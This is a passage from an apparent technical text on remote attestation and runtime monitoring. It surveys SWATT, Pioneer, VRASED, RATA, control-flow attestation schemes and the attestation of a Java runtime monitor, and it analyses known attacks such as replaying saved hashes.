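Random reads repeat some addresses before they reach others, so covering n addresses takes more than n reads. This is the coupon collector's problem, named after collectors who keep getting duplicates. If X is the number of reads needed to cover everything, Seshadri and colleagues give the bound

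Pr[X > c · n ln n] ≤ n^(1−c)

For 16 KB of memory, n is 16,384 and n ln n is about 159,000. With that many reads (c = 1), the bound on the chance of missing at least one address is 1, so it doesn't guarantee full coverage, although the chance of missing any particular altered byte is only about 1 in 16,384. Doubling the reads to 318,000 (c = 2) lowers the chance of missing even one address to about 1 in 16,384.

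Suppose each read takes 20 processor cycles on an 8 MHz device and the malware's test adds 3 cycles. An uninfected device takes 318,000 × 20 ÷ 8,000,000 = 0.80 seconds, and an infected one takes 0.91. The verifier has to detect a difference of about a tenth of a second, which is easy over a cable but harder over a slow wireless network.

### Pioneer's self-check

Pioneer applied the same idea to a PC in 2005. Checksumming all of a PC's memory would take too long, so Pioneer uses a small verification function that checksums only its own instructions. If the right answer arrives on time, the verifier trusts this function to hash a larger program together with the nonce, and then start it. Seshadri and colleagues used Pioneer to protect a monitor that repeatedly hashed the Linux kernel, and the monitor detected every publicly known rootkit (malware that hides inside the operating system) for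 that kernel series.

An attacker's best option is to run altered code while the checksum reads a clean copy. Before Pioneer, Wurster, van Oorschot and Somayaji's *A generic attack on checksumming-based software tamper resistance* described an attack of this kind on self-checking programs. Pioneer counters this by making the checksum depend on where the code runs and where it reads, so an attacker has to forge those addresses in every round. The checksum alternates additions with exclusive-or operations, as in ((a₁ ⊕ a₂) + a₃) ⊕ a₄. Changing the order almost always changes the result, which stops an attacker from rearranging the operations to save time. Part of the checksum is also kept on the stack, where the processor overwrites it if an interrupt lets other code run.

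On the 2.8 GHz Pentium 4 Xeon in the experiment, the cheapest attack cost only 0.6 cycles per round. The verifier therefore needs enough rounds for the delay to exceed any time that an attacker could gain elsewhere. If c is the clock speed, a the attacker's possible gain and o the overhead per round, the number of rounds n must satisfy

n > c × a ÷ o

The researchers allowed 0.25 ms for the network and 0.0016 ms for preloading the processor's cache. This gives 2,800,000,000 × 0.0002516 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.17 million rounds. They set the minimum at 1.25 million and doubled it to 2.5 million to allow for variation in the network.

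The researchers ran the test for two hours at each of two places on a local network. The attacker's answer was late every time. At the second place, 5 of 60 honest answers were also late, which they attributed to a poor estimate of the network delay. The margin was thin because 0.6 cycles per round over 2.5 million rounds is only 0.54 ms, in a run of about 49 ms. If the network delay could vary by 20 ms, as it easily might over the internet, the same formula would require over 93 million rounds, which would keep the computer busy for about 1.8 seconds with its interrupts off.

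Pioneer also assumes that the verifier knows the exact processor and clock speed, that the machine has one processor core running one thread, and that the machine cannot get the answer from a faster computer. No modern server fits this description. Seshadri and colleagues could not prove that their checksum code was the fastest possible, and they found places where extra instructions added no running time, which an attacker might use.

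### The dispute over software-only attestation

Francillon's *On the Difficulty of Software-Based Attestation of Embedded Devices* presents two attacks that apply to many of these schemes. The first uses a rootkit that reuses code already on the device, so it adds few instructions for a checksum to find. The second compresses the genuine code to make room for malware. This defeats schemes that fill all the spare memory so that malware has nowhere to keep a clean copy of the code. The paper also describes attacks on SWATT and on ICE, a related family of schemes, and argues that repairing them would be difficult.

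Two of SWATT's designers, Adrian Perrig and Leendert van Doorn, published a rebuttal in 2010. The dispute over the particular attacks was hard to settle because these schemes had no agreed definition of security. Armknecht, Sadeghi and colleagues traced this problem to the lack of a secret in *A Security Framework for Analysis and Design of Software Attestation* (2013). Software attestation relies instead on clues such as computing time, so the usual cryptographic arguments do not carry over. The paper proposed a formal framework to replace them.

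*RealSWATT*, by Surminski, Niesler and colleagues, adapts the approach to devices that must respond within strict time limits, such as medical equipment. A dissertation by Surminski addresses another weakness: a device without a secret cannot prove which device it is. One of its designs lets the user observe the attestation in person. Another attaches an external unit that reads the device's memory without going through its main processor.

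Software-only attestation can still be better than nothing for old equipment, provided the verifier controls the connection and knows the exact hardware. It is a poor choice against a supplier who owns the machine, because the supplier can install a faster processor.

### VRASED's small hardware additions

Hybrid designs give a small device the secret that SWATT lacked. In VRASED, a design for microcontrollers, the measuring program sits in read-only memory and is the only software that can use the device's secret key K. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, describe how it works. The program derives a one-time key from K and the verifier's challenge, and uses it to compute an HMAC, a message authentication code built from a hash function, over the program memory:

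response = HMAC(KDF(K, challenge), program memory)

KDF is the function that derives the one-time key. Meanwhile, a small circuit monitors signals inside the processor, such as the address of the current instruction and whether anything is reading or writing memory. If these signals break a rule, the circuit resets the device before the next instruction runs. The circuit is in effect a hardware runtime monitor, and its designers wrote its rules in linear temporal logic, the same notation as the rule for the chat program.

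VRASED proves two properties of its design, soundness and security. Soundness means that the device computes the HMAC correctly over the chosen memory, and that this memory cannot change during the computation. Security is defined by a game in which an attacker who controls all the ordinary software wins by producing a valid response for contents that the memory did not have. The proof shows that the attacker's chance of winning is negligible and that K does not leak.

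For the proof, the designers used an automatic model checker to show that the circuit follows its rules, took the HMAC code from a verified library, and used a theorem prover to show that the result follows from the parts together. The proof assumes that the processor behaves as documented and that nobody tampers with the hardware. Under those assumptions, it is much stronger than anything available for SWATT or Pioneer. The circuit also adds less than 1% to the processor's logic, so the maker of a new device has little reason to prefer a timing scheme.

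VRASED takes 3.6 million cycles, or about half a second at 8 MHz, to measure 4 KB. Nothing may interrupt the measurement, because malware could otherwise pause it, move into a part of memory that VRASED had already hashed, and let it continue. Half a second without interrupts may be too long for a device that controls a motor.

### The time-of-check gap

VRASED's proof covers only the memory at the time of the measurement, not what it held earlier. Measured boot has the same limit, since a fresh nonce does not make the start-up measurements any newer. An attacker can exploit this time-of-check gap by changing the code after one measurement and restoring it before the next. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon give the example of an electricity meter that reports false readings all month and has its original software restored just before the billing check.

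Suppose a verifier checks every ten minutes, and malware stays for one minute at a random time. The verifier catches it only if a check falls within that minute:

chance of detection = 1 ÷ 10 = 10%

If code is checked every ten minutes and malware is present for one minute at a random time, the chance of catching it is 10%. If the malware makes seven such visits, each at an independent random time, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. But an attacker who knows the schedule can avoid detection every time by arriving just after a check. Checking at unpredictable times, still every ten minutes on average, stops the attacker from planning around the checks and only slightly lowers the chance of catching a single visit, to 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%.

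Random timing does not help if malware can detect the measurement request and erase itself before the measurement starts. In *ERASMUS*, Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik have the device measure itself without waiting for a request, and the verifier collects the results later.

To be certain of catching every one-minute visit, the device must measure itself at least once a minute. For VRASED and 4 KB of code, that uses less than 1% of the processor's time. Faster malware is a different matter. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon consider malware that needs a million cycles, an eighth of a second at 8 MHz, to enter, do its work and leave. The device could then spend at most a million cycles on its real job between measurements:

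share left for the application = 1 ÷ (1 + 3.6) = 21.7%

The processor would spend nearly four fifths of its time on checks, and malware that only has to change one setting could be even faster. Hashing a file as large as the 140 GB model from the earlier example takes one processor 70 seconds, so it can't check the file even once a minute.

### Recording the last change with RATA

RATA, a design by De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, records when the program memory last changed. A circuit added to VRASED detects writes to that memory. In the version for devices with a secure clock, the circuit stores the time of the latest write in a small area that software can read but not alter. This area lies inside the memory that VRASED measures, so the response also authenticates the time. Malware cannot erase itself unnoticed, because erasing is also a write. If the verifier installed the approved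 code on 1 May and the recorded time is 9 May, something changed the memory on 9 May, even if the code is now correct.

Few cheap devices have a secure clock, so a second version stores the verifier's challenge instead. With invented challenges, it works like this.

| Event | Stored value afterwards | What the verifier learns |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier sends 5510 after installing the code | 5510 | The code is correct now |
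| Verifier sends 8123, with no change since | 5510 | Nothing has changed since 5510 |
| Malware enters, then restores the code | 5510 | (no check yet) |
| Verifier sends 2094 | 2094 | Something changed after 8123 |

The circuit replaces the stored value at the first genuine request after a change, so the verifier can tell which interval between requests the change fell in, but not the exact time. The device must authenticate each request, because malware could otherwise send itself the old challenge 5510 and restore the earlier stored value. The verifier must also never reuse a challenge.

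The additions are small. Compared with the unmodified processor, the version with a clock, including VRASED, needs 1.4% more logic, 1.4% more registers and 128 bits of extra memory. The version without a clock needs 3.8% more logic, 4.8% more registers and 512 bits of extra memory. RATA also saves time, because a verifier that already knows the code is correct can request a measurement of only the 32-byte stored value. This was about ten times as fast as measuring 4 KB, and it shortens the period without interrupts.

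Both versions have a proof that, if VRASED is secure, malware cannot hide a temporary change to the program memory. A restart also updates the record, which lets the verifier detect reprogramming through a cable. Presumably, a power cut therefore looks like a change too, and the verifier then has to measure the full memory again.

With several devices, the recorded times can also help rule out malware that moves from one to another to avoid each check. Suppose three devices have had correct code since 09:00, 09:20 and 08:50, and the verifier sent its requests at 10:00, 10:01 and 10:02. All three had correct code from 09:20 to 10:00, so the malware could not have been on any of them during that period. Without such a common period, the verifier cannot rule it out.

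RATA is a good choice for a new sensor or controller that must provide evidence of its code's whole history. The prototype extends a 16-bit processor that has 64 KB of address space, and no equivalent exists for servers. On a server, an operator can make code unwritable while it runs, have IMA refuse unapproved files, and measure the kernel again at random times. These steps make a temporary change harder, but they don't prove that none took place.

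### Why hashing fails for the stack and heap

RATA monitors only program memory. A running program also uses a stack, which holds local variables and the addresses to return to after each function, and a heap, which holds data created while the program runs. Code-reuse and data-only attacks usually corrupt these areas.

Hashing suits code because every unmodified copy is identical, so the verifier can know the digest in advance. The stack and heap have no such predictable digest. In the chat program, the heap contains the users' messages and fresh encryption keys, at addresses that depend on the order in which requests arrived. Many operating systems also place the stack and heap at random addresses to hinder attackers. A 64-bit message counter can have 2⁶⁴ values, each with a different digest, and nearly all could be legitimate. The verifier could compute the right digest only by repeating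 the run with the same inputs and timing, and even then the digest would be out of date after the next message.

A verifier can instead hash the parts of data memory that should stay constant. Pioneer's kernel monitor hashed the kernel's fixed tables as well as its code, since rootkits often change an address in such a table. For the parts that change, the verifier needs either rules about what is allowed or a record of the path the program took, which control-flow attestation provides. *ERAMO Effective Remote Attestation through Memory Offloading* explains that even this record can miss an attack that manipulates data pointers while the program stays on a permitted path.

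Both code and data have a fixed digest as long as their contents don't change. A model's weights are data, but the server only reads them while answering requests, so their digest stays the same, like a program's. The memory that holds each user's conversation has no fixed digest because its contents change during the conversation.

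## Attesting what the program did

Code-reuse attacks change what a program does without changing its code, so every digest stays the same. In a return-oriented attack, the most prominent kind, the attacker uses a memory error to overwrite return addresses on the stack, which tell the processor where to continue when a function ends. The new addresses point to short instruction sequences already in the program. Each sequence ends in a return that sends the processor to the next, so the attacker can chain pieces of the genuine program into a different one.

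Abera, Asokan and colleagues (2016), in *C-FLAT*, introduced control-flow attestation, which detects such attacks from a signed record of the program's path.

### A running hash over four blocks

A basic block is a stretch of instructions that the processor always runs from beginning to end. A control-flow graph shows which blocks can follow which. Suppose the chat program's sending routine has four blocks:

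- A checks whether the key exchange has finished.
- B sends the message.
- C writes an error report with debugging details.
- D ends the routine.

A leads to B if the exchange has finished and to C if it has not. B and C both lead to D. C-FLAT keeps a running hash, which works like a TPM register:

new hash = H(old hash ‖ block)

All digests here are invented. The hash starts at 0000, and both legal paths begin with H(0000 ‖ A) = 4be1, then continue as follows.

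A, B, D: H(4be1 ‖ B) = a07c, then H(a07c ‖ D) = e552

A, C, D: H(4be1 ‖ C) = 6f28, then H(6f28 ‖ D) = b3c4

The verifier works out e552 and b3c4 in advance. When the routine ends, the prover signs its final hash together with the verifier's nonce. An attacker could overflow a buffer in C and make the program jump to B, so that it sends a message before the key exchange is finished.

A, C, B, D: H(6f28 ‖ B) = 19d3, then H(19d3 ‖ D) = 70fa

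The verifier rejects 70fa because it is not on the list. An attacker could avoid rejection by flipping the flag that A reads. The program would then take the path A, B, D and report e552, which is on the list. This hash shows that the program sent a message, but the verifier needs other information to determine that the key exchange was unfinished.

To collect the path, C-FLAT's tool rewrites the program so that every branch first calls tracing code. This code passes the branch to a measurement engine in TrustZone, the TEE built into many ARM processors. The verifier also needs an ordinary measurement of the rewritten program, since an attacker could otherwise remove the calls.

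### Loops and function calls

Suppose D leads back to A whenever another message is waiting. Each message can take either of two paths, so 30 messages can produce 2³⁰ (about a billion) legal hashes, too many for the verifier to list.

C-FLAT treats each pass through a loop as a small program of its own. It starts a fresh hash at the top of the loop and counts how often each result occurs. If the program sent 27 messages and rejected 3, the report contains

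⟨e552, 27⟩, ⟨b3c4, 3⟩

The verifier now needs only two valid hashes for the loop, however many messages there are. C-FLAT also records the hash from just before the loop, which shows at what stage the program entered it. The counts do not show the order of the passes, so the three rejected messages could have come first or last.

If two parts of a program call the same encryption function, a simple control-flow graph allows the function to return to either of them. An attacker could therefore make a call from one part return to the other, and the path would still fit the graph. C-FLAT prevents this by numbering each call and its return, and accepting only paths in which the numbers match.

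### The syringe-pump test

Abera and colleagues tested C-FLAT on an open-source syringe pump, which they ported to a Raspberry Pi 2. The program had 13,000 instructions, and its graph had 332 edges, including 20 loops. They attested only the part that responds to a command, and the path record was at most 1,527 bytes long.

The researchers then attacked the pump in three ways. A return-oriented attack made it dispense liquid without a command, which produced an unknown hash. A second attack changed the variable that sets the dose. All the hashes were valid, but the loop count showed how much liquid the pump had dispensed. The third attack altered the table that translates keypad signals, so the program registered a key that nobody had pressed. The loop count revealed this attack too. However, the verifier could recognise the last two attacks only if it had the intended dose and a record of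 the keys actually pressed.

Attestation added 1.2 seconds to dispensing 0.5 ml and 4.8 seconds to dispensing 2 ml. At typical medical flow rates each of these doses takes an hour, so the overhead was between 0.03% and 0.13%. These percentages are low because a syringe pump spends most of its time waiting. The overhead would be higher on a busy server, because C-FLAT interrupts the program at every branch.

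The list of valid hashes came from running the program on sample inputs. A team that builds its list this way should expect false alarms whenever the program takes a legitimate path that the sample inputs did not cover.

### Hashes and full logs

When a hash check fails, the verifier can tell that something went wrong but not where. *Efficient Control Flow Attestation by Speculating on Control Flow Path Representations* (2025) gives this as a reason recent schemes log every branch in full.

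| | One hash for the path | Full log |
|---|---|---|
| What the verifier must know | The hash of every legal path | The program's code and graph |
| Size of the evidence | Small, plus any loop counts | Grows as the program runs |
| What an attack reveals | The path was not on the list | Which jump was illegal |

With a full log, the verifier can follow the path through the graph one jump at a time. It also keeps a shadow stack, its own list of where each function should return, and checks every logged return against it.

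Toffalini, Losiouk and colleagues (2018), in *ScaRR*, chose a middle course for programs on cloud servers. They divide the path at checkpoints, such as system calls and the tops of loops, and hash each segment separately. The verifier has a database of legal segments and makes three checks:

1. Each segment is in the database.
2. Each segment starts at the checkpoint where the previous one ended.
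3. The calls and returns agree with the shadow stack.

If block A were the only checkpoint in the chat example, the database would need just two segments for the loop. Unlike C-FLAT's counts, the list of segments also preserves the order of the messages.

On a desktop-class Intel processor, ScaRR produced between 250,000 and 400,000 segment records per second, and the verifier could check about 2 million per second. A million records took up about 80 MB, which compression reduced by more than 95% on average. At 250,000 records per second, one busy program would produce 20 MB of records per second, or about 1 MB compressed, which adds up to roughly 86 GB of compressed records a day. *ScaRR* doesn't report how much the recording slows the program down, so a team would need to measure that before using it.

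*TRACES* (Caulfield, Joia Neto and colleagues, 2024) logs every branch whose destination the verifier can't work out from the code alone. It runs on an ordinary ARM microcontroller with TrustZone. The table shows four of the eight test programs.

| Program | Normal running time | Time with logging | Log size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic sensor | 0.2 ms | 0.4 ms | 56 bytes |
| Syringe pump | 0.8 ms | 1.8 ms | 1,400 bytes |
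| GPS | 0.4 ms | 3.0 ms | 2,596 bytes |
| Binary search | 0.6 ms | 13.4 ms | 12,900 bytes |

The ultrasonic sensor program made more than 1,000 jumps, but its log took only 56 bytes because TRACES replaces simple loops with a counter. Binary search branches inside its loop, so the counter didn't help and its log took four bytes for every jump. TRACES added between 12.5 and 268 ms per run, including the time to send and check the reports. In the programs with large logs, most of the added time was spent on transmission.

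TRACES also stops a compromised device from hiding its log. It sends a report when the log is full, when a timer runs out or when the program ends. The program then stays paused until the verifier replies, and the verifier can order a repair, such as wiping the program. As a result, a network failure also stops the device. Caulfield and colleagues suggest letting the program continue until the next report is due, which gives an attacker more time but may still be the better choice for a device that controls a motor.

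A device can also block illegal jumps itself, which is called control-flow integrity. Ammar and colleagues point out that this is better for stopping an attack immediately, but does not give a remote party evidence of the path the program took. *HPCCFA* (2026) does some of both. It uses the processor's performance counters to detect illegal paths in a TEE, and can stop a compromised program there from leaking data.

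### Proof that a function ran to the end

Sometimes the verifier only needs to know that a function ran and produced a particular result. An electricity company, for instance, wants evidence that the approved metering code produced the reading it received. Measuring the code doesn't prove this, because malware could send an invented reading while the approved code sits unused in memory.

*A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2019) calls the missing evidence a proof of execution. Its design, now known as APEX, adds a circuit to VRASED. The circuit controls a one-bit flag, EXEC, that no software can write.

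1. The verifier sends a challenge and specifies which memory holds the function and which will hold its output.
2. The device starts the function at its first instruction, and the circuit sets EXEC to 1.
3. The circuit resets EXEC to 0 if anything interrupts the function, if the function stops early, or if other software changes its data.
4. The circuit also resets EXEC if anything changes the code or output before the measurement is complete.
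5. VRASED computes an HMAC over the code, the output, the challenge and EXEC.
6. The verifier computes the same HMAC from the approved code and the reported output, with EXEC set to 1. If the results match, it accepts the output.

The measurement has to come after the run. An earlier design, SMART, measured the code before starting it, which showed only that the code had started. Malware could interrupt the code and keep it from finishing.

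APEX's designers verified its circuit with the methods used for VRASED, and proved that software on the device has only a negligible chance of forging a proof of execution. APEX adds about 12% to the logic and 2% to the registers. On a server, a program in a TEE can provide similar evidence by signing its own output.

The proof does not cover bugs in the function itself. If a malicious input exploits a bug in the metering code, EXEC can stay at 1 while the function returns a false reading. *Tiny-CFA* (2020) therefore extends APEX with a log of the path the function took.

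APEX also requires the function to run without interruption, which rules out many devices that have other urgent work. *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) presents PEARTS, which removes this restriction. PEARTS lets other tasks interrupt the function but checks that they do not change its code, its data or the point where it resumes. The verifier also needs to know where each interruption occurred and how long it lasted, because malware could spoil a reading just by delaying it. PEARTS works with an unmodified version of FreeRTOS, a common operating system for small devices.

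### Attested paths and monitored events

Control-flow attestation authenticates a trace and compares it with the program's control-flow graph, while a runtime monitor compares a trace with a specification that a designer wrote, so the two can disagree about the same run. The table applies both to the four-block routine, using the earlier rule that the chat program must not send before the key exchange ends.

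| What went wrong | Path | Graph check | Events | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An overflow in C jumps to B before the exchange ends | A, C, B, D | Illegal | start, send | false |
| The developer wrote the check in A backwards | A, B, D | Legal | start, send | false |
| An overflow in B jumps to C after the exchange, which puts the key in the error report | A, B, C, D | Illegal | start, key_done, send | true |
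| An attacker changes a pointer so that B sends a private key instead of the message | A, B, D | Legal | start, key_done, send | true |

Attestation misses the developer's mistake because the graph comes from the faulty code. The monitor catches it because the rule does not depend on how the developer wrote the program. In the third row, only attestation catches the jump from B to C, because the jump is not in the graph and the monitor has no rule about error reports. Both methods miss the changed pointer.

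A verifier that receives a full log could run a monitor over it:

1. It checks the signature, the nonce and the measurement of the program.
2. It follows the log through the graph and the shadow stack.
3. It translates certain blocks into events. B becomes `send`, and K, the block that completes the key exchange, becomes `key_done`.
4. It passes the events to the monitor in order.

If the log is A, C, D, K, A, B, D, the monitor receives `key_done, send` and returns true. If the log is A, B, D, K, the monitor receives `send, key_done` and returns false.

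This is offline monitoring with an authenticated trace. The supplier can't tamper with the monitor, because it runs on the verifier's machine. The events come from the log, so the supplier also can't drop an event by deleting the line of code that reports it. Caulfield and colleagues leave the choice of analysis to the verifier. Their prototype checks only the graph and the shadow stack, so adding a monitor would take new work but no changes to the device.

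The log must preserve the order of events. If the chat program handled key exchanges and messages in the same loop, C-FLAT would report one key-exchange pass and one message pass for both logs above, apart from the rejected message. The monitor could not tell whether the program had sent a message too early. A log of jumps also contains no message contents or recipients, so the monitor can't use it to check a rule about who may receive a message.

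A proof of execution can provide trustworthy evidence of a single event, namely that a function finished and gave a certain output. It doesn't show what the rest of the program did before or after.

### Large programs and missing verifiers

Most control-flow attestation still targets small devices that run one simple program. Ammar and colleagues list support for complex software among the unsolved problems, and a large part of that problem is working out an exact control-flow graph. Toffalini and colleagues had trouble determining where some calls in C++ programs could lead. Extra edges in the graph allow some attacks to pass verification, and missing edges cause false alarms.

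Full logs also take a lot of storage and bandwidth. SpecCFA is one way to reduce both: the verifier sends the device, in advance, the sections of the execution path that are likely to recur, so the device can record them more compactly.

Ammar and colleagues also found that most research is about producing evidence, with little work on the verifier. Many papers leave the verifier for later or give it only simple checks. At the time of the survey, nobody had shown that full logs could be used, as promised, to uncover a complex attack and its cause. *On the Verification of Control Flow Attestation Evidence* (Caulfield, 2024) fills part of this gap with SABRE, a verifier that finds the instruction that corrupted the program's path. SABRE can also write a patch for two common kinds of memory error without the source code.

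For AI programs, attestation also has to cover the GPU. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot whose CPU chooses which AI model to run on its GPU. An attacker could swap the obstacle detector for another approved model that usually reports no obstacle. The CPU and GPU would each follow a legal path, so checking them separately would not reveal the swap.

WarpGuard records each GPU program launch and checks it against a list of the programs allowed at that point in the CPU's code. It also traces the path of execution on the GPU, keeping one record for each group of 32 threads that run in step. Lindenmeier and colleagues tested it with eight AI workloads on a small NVIDIA computer for robots and report moderate overhead. They assume that the operating system and GPU drivers can be trusted. WarpGuard therefore suits a robot's owner who fears outside attackers,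 but a customer who distrusts an AI supplier could not rely on it alone.

### Attacks that leave the path unchanged

Changing the pointer in the table is a data-only attack that a more detailed path log would not expose. Other data-only attacks, such as flipping the flag, change the path to another legal one. A full log at least shows the verifier which path the program took, but Ammar and colleagues caution that nobody has properly tested how well verifiers can recognise such attacks.

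Data-flow attestation adds data to the evidence, usually the program's inputs. Given the inputs and the path, a verifier can in principle rerun the program and work out what it should have sent. For the chat program, that could reveal that B sent the private key.

Repeating the run is practical for a sensor with a few numbers as input. For a chat service, the inputs include users' private messages, which the verifier may have no right to see. An exact repeat would also require the same random numbers and the same timing between threads. A supplier could run the verifier inside a TEE to keep the messages private, but the customer would need evidence about that verifier too.

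## Attesting the monitor itself

The supplier cannot tamper with a monitor that runs on the verifier's machine, but most monitors run on the same machine as the program they check. This is because they may have to stop a bad message before it leaves, or because the events they read may contain private data. An attacker who breaks into that machine has good reason to disable the monitor first, so that it raises no alarm.

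### RV-TEE and the five levels of RVsec

A group at the University of Malta has worked on this problem for several years. Its RV-TEE design combines a monitor with an HSM, which can be as simple as a USB stick. Abela and colleagues keep the secret keys in the HSM and run the rest of the application on the ordinary operating system. The monitor inspects the calls and data passing between the application and the HSM, for instance to check that no key leaves the HSM.

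The monitor also stays in the ordinary system. Moving it into the trusted part would protect it better, but Abela and colleagues want to keep that part small. Trusted hardware often has little memory, and every program added to it gives an attacker more to exploit.

One design runs the monitor in a container to protect it from malware that lacks administrator rights. The container limits the files and processes that the monitor shares with other programs. In a test with a chat program, a monitored session took about 20.04 seconds with or without the container. But the scripted sessions included pauses to imitate a user, which could hide a lot of extra computing, so the result is weak evidence of how the container would affect a busy server.

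A container does not stop an attacker who has administrator rights and can change the kernel. *RVsec* (Colombo, Curmi and Abela, 2024) therefore proposed a stack of defences, with one layer for each level of compromise.

| Level of compromise | What happens on the machine | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | Normal behaviour, perhaps with bugs | Ordinary monitors |
| Malicious behaviour | Abnormal performance | Performance and security monitors |
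| Access without privileges | Abnormal behaviour in ordinary programs | Isolation and access control for the monitor |
| Privileged access | Abnormal behaviour with administrator rights | Attestation of the monitor's code |
| Monitor compromised | The attacker controls the whole system | Tamper-evident logging |

Colombo and colleagues argue that a monitor deserves more protection than the program it checks. It is also easier to protect because it is usually already separate from that program. The attestation layer depends on the assumption that an attacker with full control of the software still cannot extract the keys from the HSM.

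### A Java prototype

In *Code Attestation for Monitor Compromise Detection*, Mifsud (2025) built the attestation layer for a Java monitor that checks a group chat program whose key exchange is designed to resist quantum computers. LARVA, a runtime verification tool, generates the monitor from its specification.

A Java program consists of classes, which the compiler turns into bytecode. The Java virtual machine (JVM) interprets the bytecode or translates it into machine code while the program runs. Mifsud measures the bytecode because the machine code varies between computers and runs. The measuring agent is a program that runs in the same JVM as the monitor and can read the monitor's classes.

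1. The verifier sends a random nonce. In the first round, the agent also returns an HMAC of the nonce to show that it can use the shared key.
2. The agent makes the JVM load every class on a fixed list. The JVM normally loads a class only when the program first needs it, so the set of loaded classes would otherwise depend on what the program had done so far.
3. The agent collects the current bytecode of each class and normalises it by removing line numbers and the names of local variables, which can differ between builds.
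4. It hashes each class separately with SHA-256, including its own code. Mifsud calls this last part self-attestation.
5. It combines the results into one global hash, H = SHA-256(nonce ‖ H₁ ‖ H₂ ‖ … ‖ Hₙ ‖ H_agent).
6. The HSM computes an HMAC of H with the shared key, and the agent sends both values to the verifier.
7. The verifier computes H from its own list of reference hashes and checks the HMAC. It also rejects any response that arrives too early or too late.

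Mifsud then tampered with the running program in five ways.

| Test | Change | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Safe tampering | A number in a monitor class went from 13 to 14 | Rejected |
| Attestation logic | The agent gained an instruction that does nothing | Rejected |
| Monitor disabling | The function that processes events returned immediately | Rejected |
| Class breaking | One flipped byte made a class malformed | Rejected |
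| Extra class | The JVM loaded a class that was not on the list | Rejected |

The monitor-disabling test is the closest to a real attack, because the monitor keeps running but never reports a violation. The verifier also rejected old, precomputed and late responses, as well as those with an altered HMAC.

Attestation raised the average load on one processor core from 7.99% to 82.12%, or from 0.50% to 5.13% of the 16-core test machine's total capacity. The average load depends on the time between challenges, which Mifsud does not give, so a team would have to measure the load at its own interval. In a talk on the same work, Mifsud and Colombo (2025) describe brief peaks of about 80%.

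### Checking a sample of the classes

To reduce the load, Mifsud had the agent hash only some of the 330 classes in each round. The nonce determined which ones, just as SWATT's challenge determined which addresses to read.

| Classes per round | Load on one core | Chance that one altered class escapes a round | Rounds to cover every class (Mifsud's estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 52.50% | 0.75 | 25 |
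| 165 | 77.32% | 0.50 | 13 |
| 248 | 81.32% | 0.25 | 9 |
| 330 | 95.57% | 0 | 1 |

The last row is higher than the 82.12% for ordinary full attestation because choosing the classes takes extra work.

The estimate of 25 rounds comes from the coupon collector's problem. Covering 330 classes with single random draws takes about 2,104 draws on average, and 2,104 ÷ 83 is about 25. This is slightly too high, because a round never includes the same class twice. Allowing for that gives about 22 or 23 rounds for samples of 83, about 10 for samples of 165 and about 5 for samples of 248.

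Covering every class takes much longer than catching one altered class. With 83 classes per round, the chance that the altered class escapes is

one round: 1 − 83 ÷ 330 ≈ 0.75

ten rounds: 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06

On average, the verifier catches the change in the fourth round. If the attacker has to alter several classes, the verifier will probably catch the changes sooner.

Full attestation every fourth round would hash about as many classes as sampling 83 every round (4 × 83 = 332). It would always catch a lasting change within four rounds, while sampling would miss it about 31% of the time. Sampling is still useful if the monitor cannot pause for long, because it spreads the hashing across rounds.

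### Answering with saved hashes

All five tests changed some code but left the agent reporting accurate measurements. Even in the attestation-logic test, the altered agent read its own code and reported the new hash. A real attacker could replace the agent with one that does not read the code.

Suppose the monitor and agent together have just two classes, with the invented digests a1b2 and 77c0. The attacker records both digests and then disables the monitor. When the verifier sends the nonce 4416, the attacker's agent computes

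H(4416 ‖ a1b2 ‖ 77c0)

and passes the result to the HSM. The HSM returns a valid HMAC because it has no way of knowing where the hash came from. The verifier accepts the response, although nobody has read the monitor's code since the attack.

This attack works because the nonce enters the calculation only after the agent has hashed the classes, so the attacker can reuse the same class hashes to answer any challenge. The hashes for 330 classes take up about 10 KB. Sampling does not help, since the attacker can look up whichever hashes the nonce selects. The time limits do not help much either, because looking up hashes is faster than computing them, and the attacker can delay the reply to avoid looking suspiciously fast.

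Hashing the nonce together with the full bytecode would force the attacker to keep clean copies of the classes, but these are small and easy to store. SWATT tried to detect this kind of substitution by the delay it causes, but Mifsud's time limits are not precise enough for that.

The design therefore assumes that only the genuine agent can request an HMAC from the HSM. Mifsud's threat model allows the attacker to change any software on the machine, and nothing in the design would stop such an attacker from using the HSM, even without knowing the key. The prototype can detect tampering with the monitor by an attacker who doesn't know about the attestation or cannot alter the agent, but not by one who has studied the protocol and has full control of the machine.

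Thomas and colleagues make this a general rule that a verifier should reject evidence if the machine could have produced it "by mere assertion rather than by actual measurement". In their message-filtering system, the TPM's signing key works only after an approved boot, and only one small program should be able to request signatures. They could not fully enforce the second restriction because Linux has no standard way to tell the TPM which program sent a request. Their workaround relies on a secret file that only the signing program can read, but somebody who briefly controls the kernel could copy that file and use it later.

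Putting the agent, the monitor and the signing key inside a TEE would make the restriction much easier to enforce. The hardware's attestation report would show which code had received the key. An attacker who controlled the host could still stop the monitor, but could not replace the agent or sign a false hash.

*HPCCFA* uses a similar arrangement. The monitored program and its monitor run in separate protected areas, and the program's attested metadata contains the monitor's hash. The program accepts a connection only from a monitor with that hash, and a remote verifier can check which monitor the metadata specifies.

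*Attestable Audit* (2026) explains that confidential virtual machines typically rely on other mechanisms, such as IMA, to detect changes after launch. For a Java monitor, the simplest approach would be to put every class in the initial image and forbid loading more. Mifsud's agent could then look for later changes to the bytecode. It would still miss attacks on the monitor's data or on the machine code that the JVM generates from the bytecode.

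### What a trusted verdict depends on

Suppose an attested monitor reports that the chat program has not broken its rule. The customer can rely on this report only if the five premises in the table are true.

| Premise | Example of a failure | What attestation contributes |
|---|---|---|
| The specification expresses the right rule | It covers only the first key exchange | Nothing, beyond identifying which specification is in use |
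| The monitor's code follows the specification | A compiler bug reverses a comparison | Nothing by itself, but it can show that the code somebody verified is the code on the machine |
| That code is running | An attacker disables the monitor | Direct evidence, as of the last measurement |
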